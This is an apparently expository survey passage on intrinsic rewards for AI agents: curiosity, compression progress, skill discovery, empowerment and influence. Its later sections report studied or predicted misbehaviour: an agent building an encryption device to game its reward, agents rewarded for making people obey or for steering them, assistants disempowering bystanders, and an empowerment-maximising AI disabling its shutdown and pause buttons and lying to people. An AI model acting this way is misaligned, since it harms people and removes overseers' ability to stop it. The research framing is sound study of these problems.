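A model that guessed 0.5 for every bit would have an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5$, or 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid.

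More surprisingly, rewarding one-step improvement, a version of the 1991 fix, did worse than moving at random. One likely reason is that it trains the model on a pattern and then tests it on the same pattern. Even if the pattern is random, the model gets slightly better at reproducing it, so the agent gets a small reward for noise. Learning progress monitoring avoids this by testing the model on observations it has not yet trained on.

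The critic learned quickly, coming within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for one moving at random. But the grid had no walls or other obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in anything more complicated.

### Noise the agent triggers itself

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) estimates information gain from the disagreement among five models trained on the same data. The models usually disagree when there is still something to learn, but if an outcome is random, they should all end up predicting the same average.

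The agent plans by imagining about 15 steps ahead, and a plan that visits the same puzzling junction three times shouldn't earn three full rewards. Conditional information gain (CIG) therefore subtracts whatever the earlier steps in the plan already cover:

$$r_t = \log\big(K_t + \sigma^2 d - c_t\big)$$

Here $K_t$ is the disagreement at step $t$, and $c_t$ is the part of it that overlaps with earlier steps. The term $\sigma^2 d$, the estimated noise $\sigma^2$ times the number of features $d$, makes very small disagreements count for little.

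Joseph and colleagues tested the CIG reward on twelve tasks, five of which had noise that depended on the agent's own actions. Three of the noisy tasks were grid worlds in which the agent had to use objects in the right order. Five other rewards almost never succeeded in any of these three: inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation, one for visiting as wide a variety of states as possible, and two for novelty within an episode. Only CIG and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that uses the same disagreement without subtracting the overlap, kept succeeding, and CIG did better on all three.

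Results were similar when a simulated four-legged robot had to explore a noisy maze. With inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation or the reward for variety, the robot stayed close to where it started, while with CIG it covered nearly as much of the maze as it did without noise. Noise mattered less in a puzzle with nine buttons, where one of the novelty rewards that had failed in the grid worlds beat CIG. That reward also did better with noise than without it, which Joseph and colleagues cannot explain.

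Plan2Explore lost coverage in the noisy maze, and the disagreement method that Hou and colleagues tested on the hill-climbing car lost a third of its coverage, even though rewarding disagreement between models should in theory make an agent immune to noise. The models probably need a lot of data before their predictions about random events agree, and until then the agent is still rewarded for investigating noise.

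### Learnable and worthless

Bhaskara and Wang's best agents avoided the noise, but the patterns they learned were just as meaningless. Each cell in the learnable half showed an arbitrary string of bits, and an agent did well by memorising the strings. This was reasonable for a test of whether agents can avoid noise, but an agent could pass without learning anything people would want to know.

A more capable agent might create such patterns instead of finding them. It could have a machine print new door plates, each with a random code that never changes, and learn the codes one after another.

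Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more elaborate version of this problem at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress there as the best and most moral goal for an AI, expecting it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an AI could make much more compression progress by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key.

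Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key that it hides from the agent. The result looks random, so the agent has to store all million bits. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with the key, the number of zeros and the name of the cipher. If this takes 300 bits, the agent has made 999,700 bits of compression progress. Discovering what the fire alarm meant saved at most 81 bits, so the encrypted zeros yield over 12,000 times as much progress. Repeating the process with a new key yields the same amount again.

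An agent's total compression progress can't exceed the number of bits it records, and the device turns 99.97% of those bits into reward, so hardly any other data could yield more reward per bit. An agent that studied paintings or the weather would have to record a lot of random detail that it could never compress.

How well these tricks work depends on the objective:

| Objective | Random display | Newly printed plate | Encrypted zeros, then the key |
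|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | reward at every look | reward until the agent learns the code | reward until the key appears |
| Learning progress | none on average | reward until the agent learns the code | reward if the agent's model can use the key |
| Information gain about lasting facts | none | 8 bits | at most 128 bits |
| Compression progress | none | none, if the agent knows that codes never change | about 999,700 bits |

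Noise and worthless learnable structure are therefore different failures, and learning progress monitoring, Curiosity-Critic and CIG address only noise. With the plates and the encrypted zeros, a reward for learning works as intended because the agent does learn something, but nobody needs what it has learned.

Today's agents would probably not be drawn to the encrypted zeros, because a neural network that predicts observations is unlikely to learn to decrypt a modern cipher. The agents are more likely to be drawn to the printed plates.

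Yudkowsky later used the exchange to make a broader point, in a talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A designer who proposes a goal imagines some good ways of achieving it and checks that they score well. But an AI may consider plans that the designer never thought of. Arbital expresses this with two measures, $U$ for the goal the AI has and $V$ for what the designer cares about:

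$$\mathbb{E}[U|\pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U|\pi_1] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}[V|\pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V|\pi_1]$$

In Schmidhuber's case, $\pi_1$ is doing science and art, and $\pi_0$ is building the device. People tend to overlook plans like $\pi_0$ because they find such plans unattractive. Tests may not reveal the problem either, if the AI can't build the device when it is tested.

### Would a better learner see through it?

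The device works only if the agent cannot find the key itself. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines this using a similar puzzle from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator turns a seed of $n$ bits into a sequence of $2^n$ bits, so a 30-bit seed produces just over a billion bits. A learner with limited computing power has to store the whole sequence until someone reveals the seed.

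If computing time is unlimited, the trick doesn't work. The agent can store a short program that tries every possible seed and keeps the one that matches the start of the sequence. This program is about as short as one containing the seed, so the agent gains nothing from seeing the seed.

Looks also considers a rule that counts computing time by adding one bit to a description's length each time its running time doubles. For the million encrypted zeros, an agent without the key would store about 128 bits of the stream to recognise the right key, and the search time would add about 135 bits. With the key, it would store 128 bits, and the decryption time would add about 20. Revealing the key would therefore save about 115 bits, a tiny fraction of the original reward.

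However, both answers assume a search that the agent could not carry out. Schmidhuber designed compression progress for learners with limited computing power, and Looks points out that these are the learners the puzzle works on. More powerful hardware would not remove the problem. *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (Omohundro, 2014) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the visible universe could have performed at most $10^{122}$ operations since the Big Bang. That is roughly $2^{406}$, so even a computer the size of the universe could not have tried every 500-bit key. An agent that could break 128-bit keys would only have to build a device with longer keys, and each extra bit would reduce its reward by one bit.

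If the agent were rewarded for epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner extracts, it would gain much less from the device, because the best program for the encrypted zeros is only a few hundred bits long once the agent has the key. But the agent could turn to another pointless source of structure, such as the rule 54 cellular automaton, which had high epiplexity in Finzi and colleagues' experiments.

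### Would the agent expect the key?

An agent that followed Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule for forecasting breakthroughs would soon give up on an encrypted stream if it had no reason to expect a key, which is the right decision.

But the same rule favours whatever produced the latest breakthrough, which is the device once it has revealed a key. The key is also an extreme case of what Herrmann and Schmidhuber find most interesting, because it is a small observation that shortens the description of much of the agent's past.

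They give three reasons why an agent may struggle to learn good forecasts from its own past rewards. Things become boring as the agent learns about them, finding out whether something is worth studying can take a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which observation caused an improvement. None of these would be much of a problem with the device, because its value doesn't fade, each trial is quick, and the improvement comes as soon as the key appears. An agent could therefore learn to rely on it more easily than on almost any real subject of study.

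The objection is especially relevant to AI systems that produce their own training material. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a cycle in which a system, such as a language model, learns from data, generates new data or tasks, and learns from those. They want this cycle to run without people filtering the material, and ask how the system can generate things that are both new to it and learnable. Encrypted zeros followed by a key meet both conditions. Such cycles are known to risk model collapse, in which a model gets worse by training carelessly on its own output. A compression reward could help prevent collapse, but the system could still fill its training data with pointless puzzles.

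### Making the trick less profitable

Penalizing the agent for the work of building and running the device would probably discourage science before it stopped rewarding the device. An ordinary computer can encrypt a million bits in a fraction of a second, while most scientific discoveries take far more work for each bit they save.

Another option is to reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a trick. If each repeat earned half as much as the one before, the agent could never get more than about 2 million bits from encrypted zeros. But the designer would have to define what counts as a repeat. The agent could encrypt prime numbers next, or switch to another cipher. Arbital argues that when a designer penalises one bad plan, the best remaining plan is often a close variant of it. The penalty could also reduce the reward for useful work, since a biologist who sequences one genome after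 another is repeating a method too.

One could instead measure how much the agent's record grows from before the device starts to after the key appears. It grows by about 300 bits, so the agent would lose reward by using the device. But the agent would also lose reward by observing almost anything new, and would do best in Schmidhuber's dark room, where it has nothing to record. Comparing the old and new models on the same history avoids this problem, but it is also why the agent gains reward from the device.

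Looks suggests weighting the progress by how important the data are:

$$r_{int} = \sum_i w_i\,\big[L_{old}(D_i) - L_{new}(D_i)\big]$$

Here $D_i$ is one kind of data and $w_i$ is its importance. Encrypted zeros would get zero weight, while books and pictures of human faces would get positive weights. Looks thinks people's curiosity already works like this, which would explain why they care so much about faces and relationships. He calls the weighted version less elegant but perhaps more practical.

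With good weights, the agent would gain nothing from encrypted zeros or random door codes. But the formula doesn't determine the weights, so they would have to come from another source, such as human judgement. They would also need to cover unusual cases. For example, if books have a high weight, the agent could encrypt a book it has already read and then reveal the key to itself, and the designer would have to decide whether that counts as reading.

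## Whether the meaning comes from the formula or from the variables it is applied to

Looks wanted to add importance weights to the reward. A designer can also keep the formula and change what goes into it, for example by computing the reward from the rooms a robot visits instead of from its camera images. One view is that an information-based reward works well once it has meaningful variables, and another is that all the meaning comes from the designer's choice of those variables.

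The dispute turns on a mathematical fact. Mutual information stays the same when someone relabels the values of either variable one to one:

$$I(f(S);\,g(Z)) = I(S;Z)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ rename every value and never give two values the same name. For discrete values, such as rooms, renaming leaves mutual information unchanged because the formula uses only probabilities, and each new name has the same probability as the old one. For continuous quantities, such as positions, stretching the scale changes the probability densities, but *Estimating Mutual Information* shows that the joint density and the product of the individual densities change by the same factor, which cancels. *Beyond Normal* (2023) gives a formal proof for continuous mappings.

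Suppose a robot uses each of its eight skills equally often. If each skill produces a different finger twitch, an observer who can identify the skill from the twitch gains $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. The observer would gain the same 3 bits if each skill took the robot to a different room. Mutual information therefore doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are or how much they matter. Noisy sensors can hide small differences, but a robot with good finger sensors can still get all 3 bits from twitches alone.

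The number can change if the new labels merge values that used to be separate:

| What the observer sees | Eight twitches in one room | Eight rooms, fingers still |
|---|---|---|
| Full state of the robot | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Finger positions only | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Room only | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Whether the room has a fire exit (two do) | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |

A designer can make the robot explore the building by hiding its fingers from the observer. The fact in the last row may be the most useful thing to know about a room, but it provides the fewest bits.

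### Skills that a network can tell apart

This problem arises in skill discovery. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) rewards an agent for the mutual information between the skill it chooses, called an option, and the state in which it ends up. If one option leads to one place and two others both lead to another, the agent effectively has only two options and can earn at most 1 bit.

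The exact probability of each skill given the state is hard to obtain, so the agent relies on the estimate of the second network, called the discriminator. If $q(z|s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to skill $z$ in state $s$, then

$$I(S;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(z|s) - \log_2 p(z)\big]$$

The right side is a lower bound that gets closer to the true value as the discriminator improves. The agent's reward is the quantity inside the brackets. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is zero when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1/8, 2 bits at 1/2, and nearly 3 bits when the discriminator is almost certain. After that, making the skills more distinct adds almost no reward.

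In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) applied the reward to every state along the way instead of only the last. They also rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible, because a slight difference is enough to make two skills distinguishable. Skills that act randomly in nearby states are easy to confuse, so this should push them towards states that are further apart. A simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line.

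Randomness did not always prevent trivial skills. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that relabelling gives the objective infinitely many equally good solutions, so an agent usually settles on whichever is easiest to learn. When they gave the ant a continuous range of skills, DIAYN taught it to strike various poses on the spot. On both the ant and the half-cheetah, DIAYN and a similar method, DADS, changed the robot's state less than random actions did. When the half-cheetah had to jump hurdles, longer skill training made both methods do worse. Park and colleagues attribute this to the objective rewarding predictable behaviour, since a discriminator can identify a still pose more reliably than a jump.

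### Deciding what counts as a big difference

One remedy is to restrict the variables by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so different poses in the same place no longer earned a reward. The ant then did better at walking to a series of points. But the designer has to know in advance that location matters, and the agent may neglect skills that don't involve travelling.

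Another remedy is to reward distance between states. Park, Choi and colleagues used ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which rewards large changes. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) points out that a robot may then wave its own arm, which is easy, instead of moving the object in front of it. To avoid this, *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) proposed a distance that accounts for how hard a change is to control.

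Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, used the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Their method learns a map, $\phi$, on which a single step can cover at most one unit. Each skill $z$ is a direction on the map, and the reward is the progress made in that direction:

$$r = \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z, \qquad \|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\| \le 1$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are successive states. A twitch that takes two steps can move the robot at most two units on the map, but walking to a room 200 steps away can move it up to 200 units.

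In tests against 11 earlier methods, only METRA learned varied ways of moving around for both a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid using camera images alone. Methods that rewarded pure exploration mostly produced chaotic movement, because there are endless new combinations of joint angles to try. The floor was coloured so that the images showed where the robot was, which made the task somewhat easier.

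The number of steps is still a poor measure of importance. Turning on the sprinklers and turning on a decorative lamp may each take one step. When getting from A to B takes more steps than getting back, METRA also uses the smaller number. Breaking a vase can take one step and be impossible to undo, but METRA would treat the broken and whole vase as at most one unit apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge that their measure may be too restrictive in such cases and suggest using a distance that depends on direction.

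### Is METRA mutual information after all?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success doesn't require giving up mutual information. They show that the way METRA learns its map closely approximates maximising a lower bound on mutual information between skills and pairs of successive states. The reward for the agent's actions is a lower bound on

$$I(S,S';Z) - I\big(S,S';\,\phi(S')-\phi(S)\big)$$

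The first term is the familiar one, and subtracting the second penalises information in the agent's movements on the map, which encourages exploration in this setting. This analysis led to a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which did about as well as METRA across six simulated robot environments.

In Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, however, CSF failed to discover skills when the reward was plain mutual information. Its discriminator also had to score a skill by comparing the skill's direction with the agent's movement on the map, and three other ways of scoring were "catastrophic for performance". Exact mutual information between skills and states doesn't depend on the network used to estimate it, so these large differences must come from the choice of estimator and the extra term in the reward that worked. That version rewards movement across a map, as METRA does.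 The experiments therefore show that a method built from mutual information can work well, but not that mutual information alone favours useful skills.

In 2026 researchers were still using both approaches, usually with some guidance about what should count. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes the typical objective as mutual information between a skill and "specific aspects" of the robot's behavior, so someone has to choose the aspects. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on the distance methods and adds knowledge of the symmetries of the space. *COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that steer the agent towards regions people prefer or skills that fit human values, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses human feedback.

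### Novelty in words instead of pixels

The same question arises for agents rewarded for novelty, because someone has to decide when two observations count as the same. In a three-dimensional world, a table seen from two angles produces very different images. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) compares images through language instead. A person would probably describe every picture on a noisy television as "a TV with no signal", so the pictures would soon stop counting as novel.

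Tam and colleagues kept two standard novelty formulas and changed only the representation. One formula, Never Give Up, rewards an agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited in the episode. The original version compares states by their inverse-dynamics visual features. Tam and colleagues replaced these features with embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a network already trained on images and their captions. In some experiments they embedded a caption of the scene provided by the simulator, and in others they embedded the image itself, so the agent needed no captions.

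In a simulated city, agents using captions explored up to three times as much area as agents using the original visual features, and agents using image embeddings explored twice as much. In a simulated house, both kinds of language-based agent learned to lift and place objects with 50–70% better sample efficiency. The improvement was 18–38% when the agent had to find a teddy bear or a rubber duck among other objects in several rooms. Embeddings from a network trained only to name single objects helped with lifting and placing but made the search worse. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) also found that the same exploration methods did better when their rewards used language than when they used the state directly.

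A reward for visual novelty can also miss important changes. In the video games of *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a new line of dialogue in a familiar box changes so little of the screen that it earns little visual reward. *GameBoyWorlds* adds a separate reward for new text and a weight to balance the two.

Captions leave out the random detail in static, but they can also leave out useful detail. A caption might describe the plate on the locked door as "a metal plate with a code on it", whichever of the 256 codes it showed. An agent rewarded for new captions would then have no reason to read the code, even though the code is the only useful detail on the plate and the agent might need it to get in.

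### What would tell the two readings apart

People who consider the formula sound can point out that it was never meant to choose its own variables. Shannon's engineer also had to decide what to treat as the message. Tam and colleagues got large improvements from existing formulas by changing the representation, but the agent could not have used captions alone to tell which scenes were new to it.

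The opposing argument is that swapping the captions "the sprinklers are on" and "the lamp is on" throughout an agent's experience would not change the mutual information between its skills and the captions. Meaning can affect mutual information only through which states share a label and how likely they are. With embeddings, the distances between labels matter too, but those distances come from the network that produced the embeddings. A reward computed from people's captions also loses much of the independence from meaning that intrinsic rewards are supposed to have.

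The relabelling argument is correct for exact mutual information, but the formula can still matter. For example, agents looking at the same noisy images behave very differently when rewarded for prediction error than when rewarded for learning progress. It is unclear how much a better formula can help find what people consider meaningful, but experiments can test this by changing the variables and the formula separately.

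Tam and colleagues ran half of such a test. They rewarded an agent for scenes whose captions a network could not yet predict. They then replaced the real captions with ones that a fixed random function assigned to visually similar images, keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents did better with the real captions. The shuffled captions still helped agents learn lifting faster than a purely visual reward did, but failed on the placing and finding tasks. Coarse labels can therefore help even when they are meaningless, but the harder tasks needed labels that matched the world. This is good evidence against relying on the formula alone, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect meaningful variables to help.

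The other half is to keep the variables and change the formula. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in which a language model practised mathematics and earned a bonus for correct answers unlike its earlier ones. Two of the novelty formulas used the same features from inside the model:

| Training method | Average score on five mathematics tests |
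|---|---|
| No novelty bonus | 45.63 |
| No novelty bonus, four times as many steps | 47.28 |
| Distance from the nearest earlier answers | 47.37 |
| Elliptical bonus, which favours directions that earlier answers rarely covered | 48.06 |

The choice of formula made some difference, but a gap of 0.69 points on one small model is weak evidence. The bonus also went only to correct answers, so an outside check had already determined which answers were valuable. *ExTra* (2026) also limits its bonus to correct answers, because a model could otherwise earn it by giving new wrong answers. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026), where an agent learns which features matter for its skills, two ways of estimating novelty mostly identified the same features, although one separated them more clearly from irrelevant features.

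A more decisive test would give an agent accurate captions for things of very different importance, such as sprinklers and lamps that are equally easy to switch on. If some formula led the agent to study the sprinklers first, without weights or human ratings, that formula would be contributing something the captions did not. Mutual information can't favor the sprinklers, because swapping the two captions leaves it unchanged.

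Another test would give the agent only raw images and let it find its own variables. If those variables worked as well for people's tasks as variables learned from captions, people would not have needed to supply the meaning. METRA is some evidence that this can work, since it learned its map without captions or task rewards. But most of its tests involved moving from place to place, where the number of steps between two states is already a good measure of how different they are.

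## Whether the objectives reward control over people

An agent's empowerment depends on which variables count as outcomes. If those variables include people's actions, people can become one of the agent's best sources of reward, because a person can respond to far more signals than a lamp or a door can.

Suppose someone will carry out any of eight commands from an agent, and each command leads to a different result. That person adds up to $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, to the agent's empowerment. Someone who ignores the agent adds none. Someone who carries out four of the commands and does nothing for the other four adds at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, because the agent can get only five different results. The agent would gain 0.68 bits by overcoming the four refusals, regardless of what the refused commands were.

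The number would be the same whether the agent used threats, lies, payment or good reasons. The measure rewards predictable responses, so a contrary person who answered each command with a different but predictable act would also add 3 bits. But obedience is the most obvious way for a person to respond predictably to many commands.

Other agents' independence can also reduce an agent's empowerment. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied groups in which each agent maximises its own empowerment and treats what the others do as noise. In one test, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the tips. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its own pendulum upright and hold the weaker one back through the tendon. When the two were about equally strong, both could get upright together,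 though each then had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. Neither agent was rewarded for dominating the other, and the stronger one did so only because this gave it more control over its own pendulum.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for influencing one another. To calculate the reward, agent $k$ considers the other actions it could have taken and works out how agent $j$ would have responded to each. The average of these responses is how $j$ would behave without taking $k$ into account. The reward is the divergence between $j$'s behaviour given what $k$ actually did and this average, added up over all the other agents:

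$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big(p(a^j|a^k,s^j)\,\|\,p(a^j|s^j)\big)$$

Here $a^k$ and $a^j$ are the two agents' actions and $s^j$ is what $j$ can observe.

Suppose $k$ moves half the time and stands still otherwise. Agent $j$ goes left nine times in ten when $k$ moves and one time in ten when $k$ stands still, so on average it goes left half the time. Either action by $k$ shifts $j$'s chances from 50–50 to 90–10, one way or the other, and $k$ receives the divergence between the two distributions, 0.53 bits, as its reward. The average of this divergence over $k$'s actions is, by definition, the mutual information between the two agents' actions. The reward is therefore a form of effective empowerment in which the outcome is another agent's choice.

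Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where five agents collect apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. Everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent can gain by leaving the sacrifices to others. In both games, groups with the influence reward eventually earned more in total than groups without it. In one *Cleanup* run, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so another agent that couldn't see the apples could tell from these movements whether there were any.

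In a simpler test, one agent could either free another from a box or keep eating apples. It never opened the box when it was rewarded only for apples, but did so in 88% of runs with the influence reward. An agent in a box has few ways to respond, so letting it out was a good way to influence it.

The best explanation of why influence helped comes from another version of the experiment, in which agents could send one another messages and the influence reward applied only to those messages. Listeners chose their actions purely to earn task rewards, so they had no reason to respond to a message that didn't help them. Across 100 training settings, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Jaques and colleagues note that the agents met repeatedly, so a sender of unreliable messages would have lost its influence.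 This protection, they add, might be missing in one-off encounters. They also accept that an agent might use its actions, rather than messages, to influence others in uncooperative ways.

A sender can send many false messages even to people who deal with it repeatedly, as the office fire alarm shows. At the original costs, an honest alarm is worth $98 a day to the office workers and gives whoever controls it 0.08 bits of influence a day. Now suppose the controller adds enough false alarms for it to ring on 40% of days instead of 1%. When it rings, the chance of fire is then 2.5%, just above the 2% at which leaving is worthwhile, so workers who know exactly how unreliable the alarm is should still leave. The controller's influence rises to 0.97 bits a day, while the alarm's value to the workers falls to $20 a day. Listeners who can't be fooled in the long run can avoid net harm from the messages,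 but a sender rewarded for influence may still help them much less than it could.

Listeners have less protection if they value the contact itself. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) put two agents on a circle where each could bump into the other, the other's "shadow" or a fixed object. The agents preferred each other when they were rewarded for influencing and being influenced. Curiosity alone did not produce this preference, which is weak evidence from a very simple world against Musk's hope that a curious AI would favour people.

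Fernando and colleagues then gave the first agent a task reward that depended on which half of the circle the second agent was in. The second agent earned nothing for being in either half. When the agents were also rewarded for mutual influence, the first learned to guide the second to the correct half by making the interaction rewarding. Without the mutual influence rewards, the second agent did not cooperate. Fernando and colleagues see this as a basis for cooperation, and it may well be one, but it also lets one agent steer another towards a goal that brings the other no benefit beyond the interaction itself.

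An agent could also earn a reward for learning about a person, and the number of bits would again be a poor guide to what it should ask. A random four-digit bank PIN has 13.3 bits of entropy, while a yes-or-no question about an allergy that affects 1% of people has only 0.08 bits. A chatbot with this reward would have a much stronger incentive to find out the user's PIN than to ask about the allergy before suggesting a recipe.

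### Maximising the user's empowerment

Cannell's proposal to maximise people's empowerment instead of the AI's own would remove the reward for making people obey. Researchers had already tried versions of it in small worlds. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random sequences of moves and measuring how much the final states varied. An assistant could then try to increase that variation without knowing where the person wanted to go. The estimate is simple, but it can also rise when the final states vary because of chance rather than the person's choices.

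Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a paper from 2024, point out that Du's method is hard to use in larger worlds and doesn't necessarily help people reach the goals they have. They proposed to maximise the person's effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \,|\, s_t)\Big]$$

$a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. Because the sum includes later moments, the assistant can increase it by acting now in ways that give the person more influence later. The assistant learns from experience which future states tend to follow which actions, so it doesn't need a model of what the person wants.

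The method did better than earlier ones at helping a simulated person get around obstacles, and it also worked in *Overcooked*, a game in which players prepare meals together. Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose good actions. Raising empowerment therefore raises the lowest average reward the person could be getting. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that possible goals are spread evenly. Even then, the guarantee is about an average over goals, so it allows an assistant to be little help with the one goal a particular person has.

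Shah and colleagues also tested agents that maximise another agent's empowerment. A weak pendulum helped in this way got upright in many cases where it couldn't have alone. But when 99 members of a simulated flock maximised the empowerment of one leader, they lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could move differently from the rest.

### Bystanders

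An assistant that serves one person can take power from others who happen to be nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment and measure it as

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{assistant})$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode. It is calculated once with a reference assistant that acts at random and once with the trained assistant. A positive $D_B$ means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

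In their tests, a user and a bystander walked to goals on a 5×5 grid, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them reached the old one. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

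| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant made a narrow passage with boxes and stood in it. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, and Yang and colleagues think this removed the incentive to freeze it.

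The most capable assistants did much less harm when they maximised the user's empowerment than when they inferred the user's goal, but even then they disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts.

Whether some of these cases count as disempowerment also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box that the assistant never moved. The baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander, so failing to help counted as disempowerment. It would not have counted if the baseline had been no assistant.

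Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The method gave both people equal weight, and they acknowledge that there is no obviously correct way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

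### Power for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that covers everyone the AI might affect. They revised it a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which derives most of its form from explicit axioms. Both versions measure power by how many goals a person could achieve, given how that person would really behave. In the 2026 version, the power of person $h$ is

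$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $C_g$ is the chance that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they wanted to, with later success counting for less. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose among $k$ certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2)$, or zero.

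The power of the whole population is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

People with little power contribute most to the sum, so the AI gains most by helping them. The parameter $\xi$ controls how strong this preference is. The 2025 paper sets it to 1, so that no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options.

Gains to two other people can make up for one person losing their last bit, though. If three people have 1 bit each, $P$ is −0.58. If the AI takes away one person's bit and raises the other two to 3 bits each, $P$ rises to −0.32. A general rule in the 2026 paper implies that $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(n+1)$ to protect someone's last bit against gains to $n$ others who start with 1 bit each. That is about 20 for a million others and 33 for eight billion.

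Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI with this objective would behave well in many ways. It would limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. It would usually divide resources equally and follow social norms that help people achieve their goals. It would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In their example, a patient person makes a mistake 10% of the time when giving or confirming an order. By their formula, the person's chance of getting what they want, slightly reduced for delay, is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. Asking for a second confirmation would lower this figure slightly, because the extra delay would outweigh the reduction in mistakes.

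Other predictions are less reassuring. The AI would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would end its help for good. If its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too, so people could find the AI hardest to stop when they depended on it most. It might also gain more power than it gave people, for example by doing research whose results only it could understand.

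The AI might even give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose a sound bank is about to fail because every customer plans to withdraw their money, expecting the others to do the same. An AI could save the bank by telling everyone that nobody else is worried. The lie would leave everyone able to achieve more goals. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they happen only when human power increases overall as a result. They suggest that designers could add a penalty for the gap between what people expect of one another and what they actually do.

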